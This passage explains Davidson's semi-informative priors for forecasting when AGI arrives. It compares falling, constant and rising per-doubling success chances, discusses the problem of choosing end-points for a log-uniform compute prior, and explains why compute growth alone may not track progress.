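|---|---|---|---|
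| Next tenfold increase, from 10^21 FLOP | 17% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| From 10^24 FLOP | 11% | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| From 10^27 FLOP | 8.3% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| From 10^33 FLOP | 5.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| From 10^40 FLOP | 4.0% | 7.7% | 17% |
| AGI by 2036, low scenario | 31% | 24% | 15% |
| AGI by 2036, high scenario | 46% | 40% | 28% |

In the low scenario, the falling shape gives slightly more than twice the forecast of the rising one, so the gap is just above the factor of 2 that Davidson expects between reasonable distributions. His rule of thumb assumes that forecasters agree about the early chances. If they agree about the far end instead, the shape matters more. It matters less when the forecast starts from the current compute record, close to 10^27 FLOP, where the three shapes differ by a factor of only 1.6.

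### Why the prior handles end-points badly

The falling shape gives such high forecasts because it has a long tail, which is also one reason Davidson gave AGI only a 50% chance by the evolutionary anchor. Under the formula x/(M + x), the chance of AGI reaches 80% at four times the median number of doublings, 90% at nine times and 95% at nineteen times.

Davidson considers someone who knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and is 90% confident that it needs no more than 10^40. Under this prior, the 90% point, which is 20 orders of magnitude above the start, must be nine times as far from it as the median is. The median is therefore only 2.2 orders of magnitude above the start, and this person has to think AGI is more likely than not by 10^23 FLOP.

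Becoming more confident that 10^40 FLOP would be enough makes this worse. At 95% confidence, the median falls to about one order of magnitude of extra compute, just above 10^21 FLOP, and the chance of AGI in the first small increase more than doubles. But learning that 10^40 FLOP will almost certainly be enough is no reason to think that 10^21 probably is. The objection succeeds on this point, as Davidson accepts.

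It is hard to find an end-point that isn't arbitrary. If the log-uniform distribution ended at 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^41, with 20% of the probability still beyond the end-point, the forecasts for 2036 would rise to 22% and 42%. If it ended at 10^50, they would fall to 10% and 19%. Davidson warns that an arbitrary end-point gives arbitrary probabilities, and that the chance per doubling drops abruptly once compute has passed it.

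A rising chance of success would be strange without an end-point, which is why Davidson rejects a normal distribution over the time until AGI. Its tails are so thin that, far enough out, each year of failure would make the forecaster more confident that AGI would arrive the next year. After 500 years without AGI, most people would start to wonder whether they had misjudged the problem. The log-uniform distribution allows for this doubt by setting aside a 20% chance that the end-point is wrong. If the record reached 10^40 FLOP without AGI, the forecaster would give the next tenfold increase a 17% chance of success and be 83% sure that the end-point was wrong.

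So the right shape for the prior depends on how much someone trusts the estimate of evolution's compute. Davidson gives the log-uniform version a quarter of the weight, which seems a fair compromise for a forecaster who finds the estimate somewhat informative but wouldn't rely on it.

### Compute alone may not produce progress

Giving every doubling of compute the same chance of producing AGI makes sense only if ideas for using compute improve roughly as fast as the supply grows. Developers in 1956, for example, would not have known what to do with a modern data centre. When compute grows faster than the ideas for using it, the prior counts trials that could hardly have succeeded.

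Growth in compute is also evidence about progress. Companies tend to pay for a much larger training run when the last one went well, so a doubling that comes from a bigger budget is a better sign of progress than one that comes from cheaper chips. Davidson notes a similar effect in the researcher-year version, where a rapidly growing workforce suggests that earlier research succeeded, but he doesn't model it in either version.

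Davidson gives compute only part of the weight. Counting doublings takes more speculative reasoning than counting years, but it also uses more information about the effort going into AI. He finds these reasons for and against relying on doublings about equally persuasive, and weights the three kinds of trial equally.

The average doesn't show how much his forecasts of 4%, 8% and 15% differ, since three forecasts of 9% would have the same average. Someone who only wants to maximise expected value can ignore the difference, but anyone who mainly wants to avoid being badly unprepared should pay attention to the 15% from compute.
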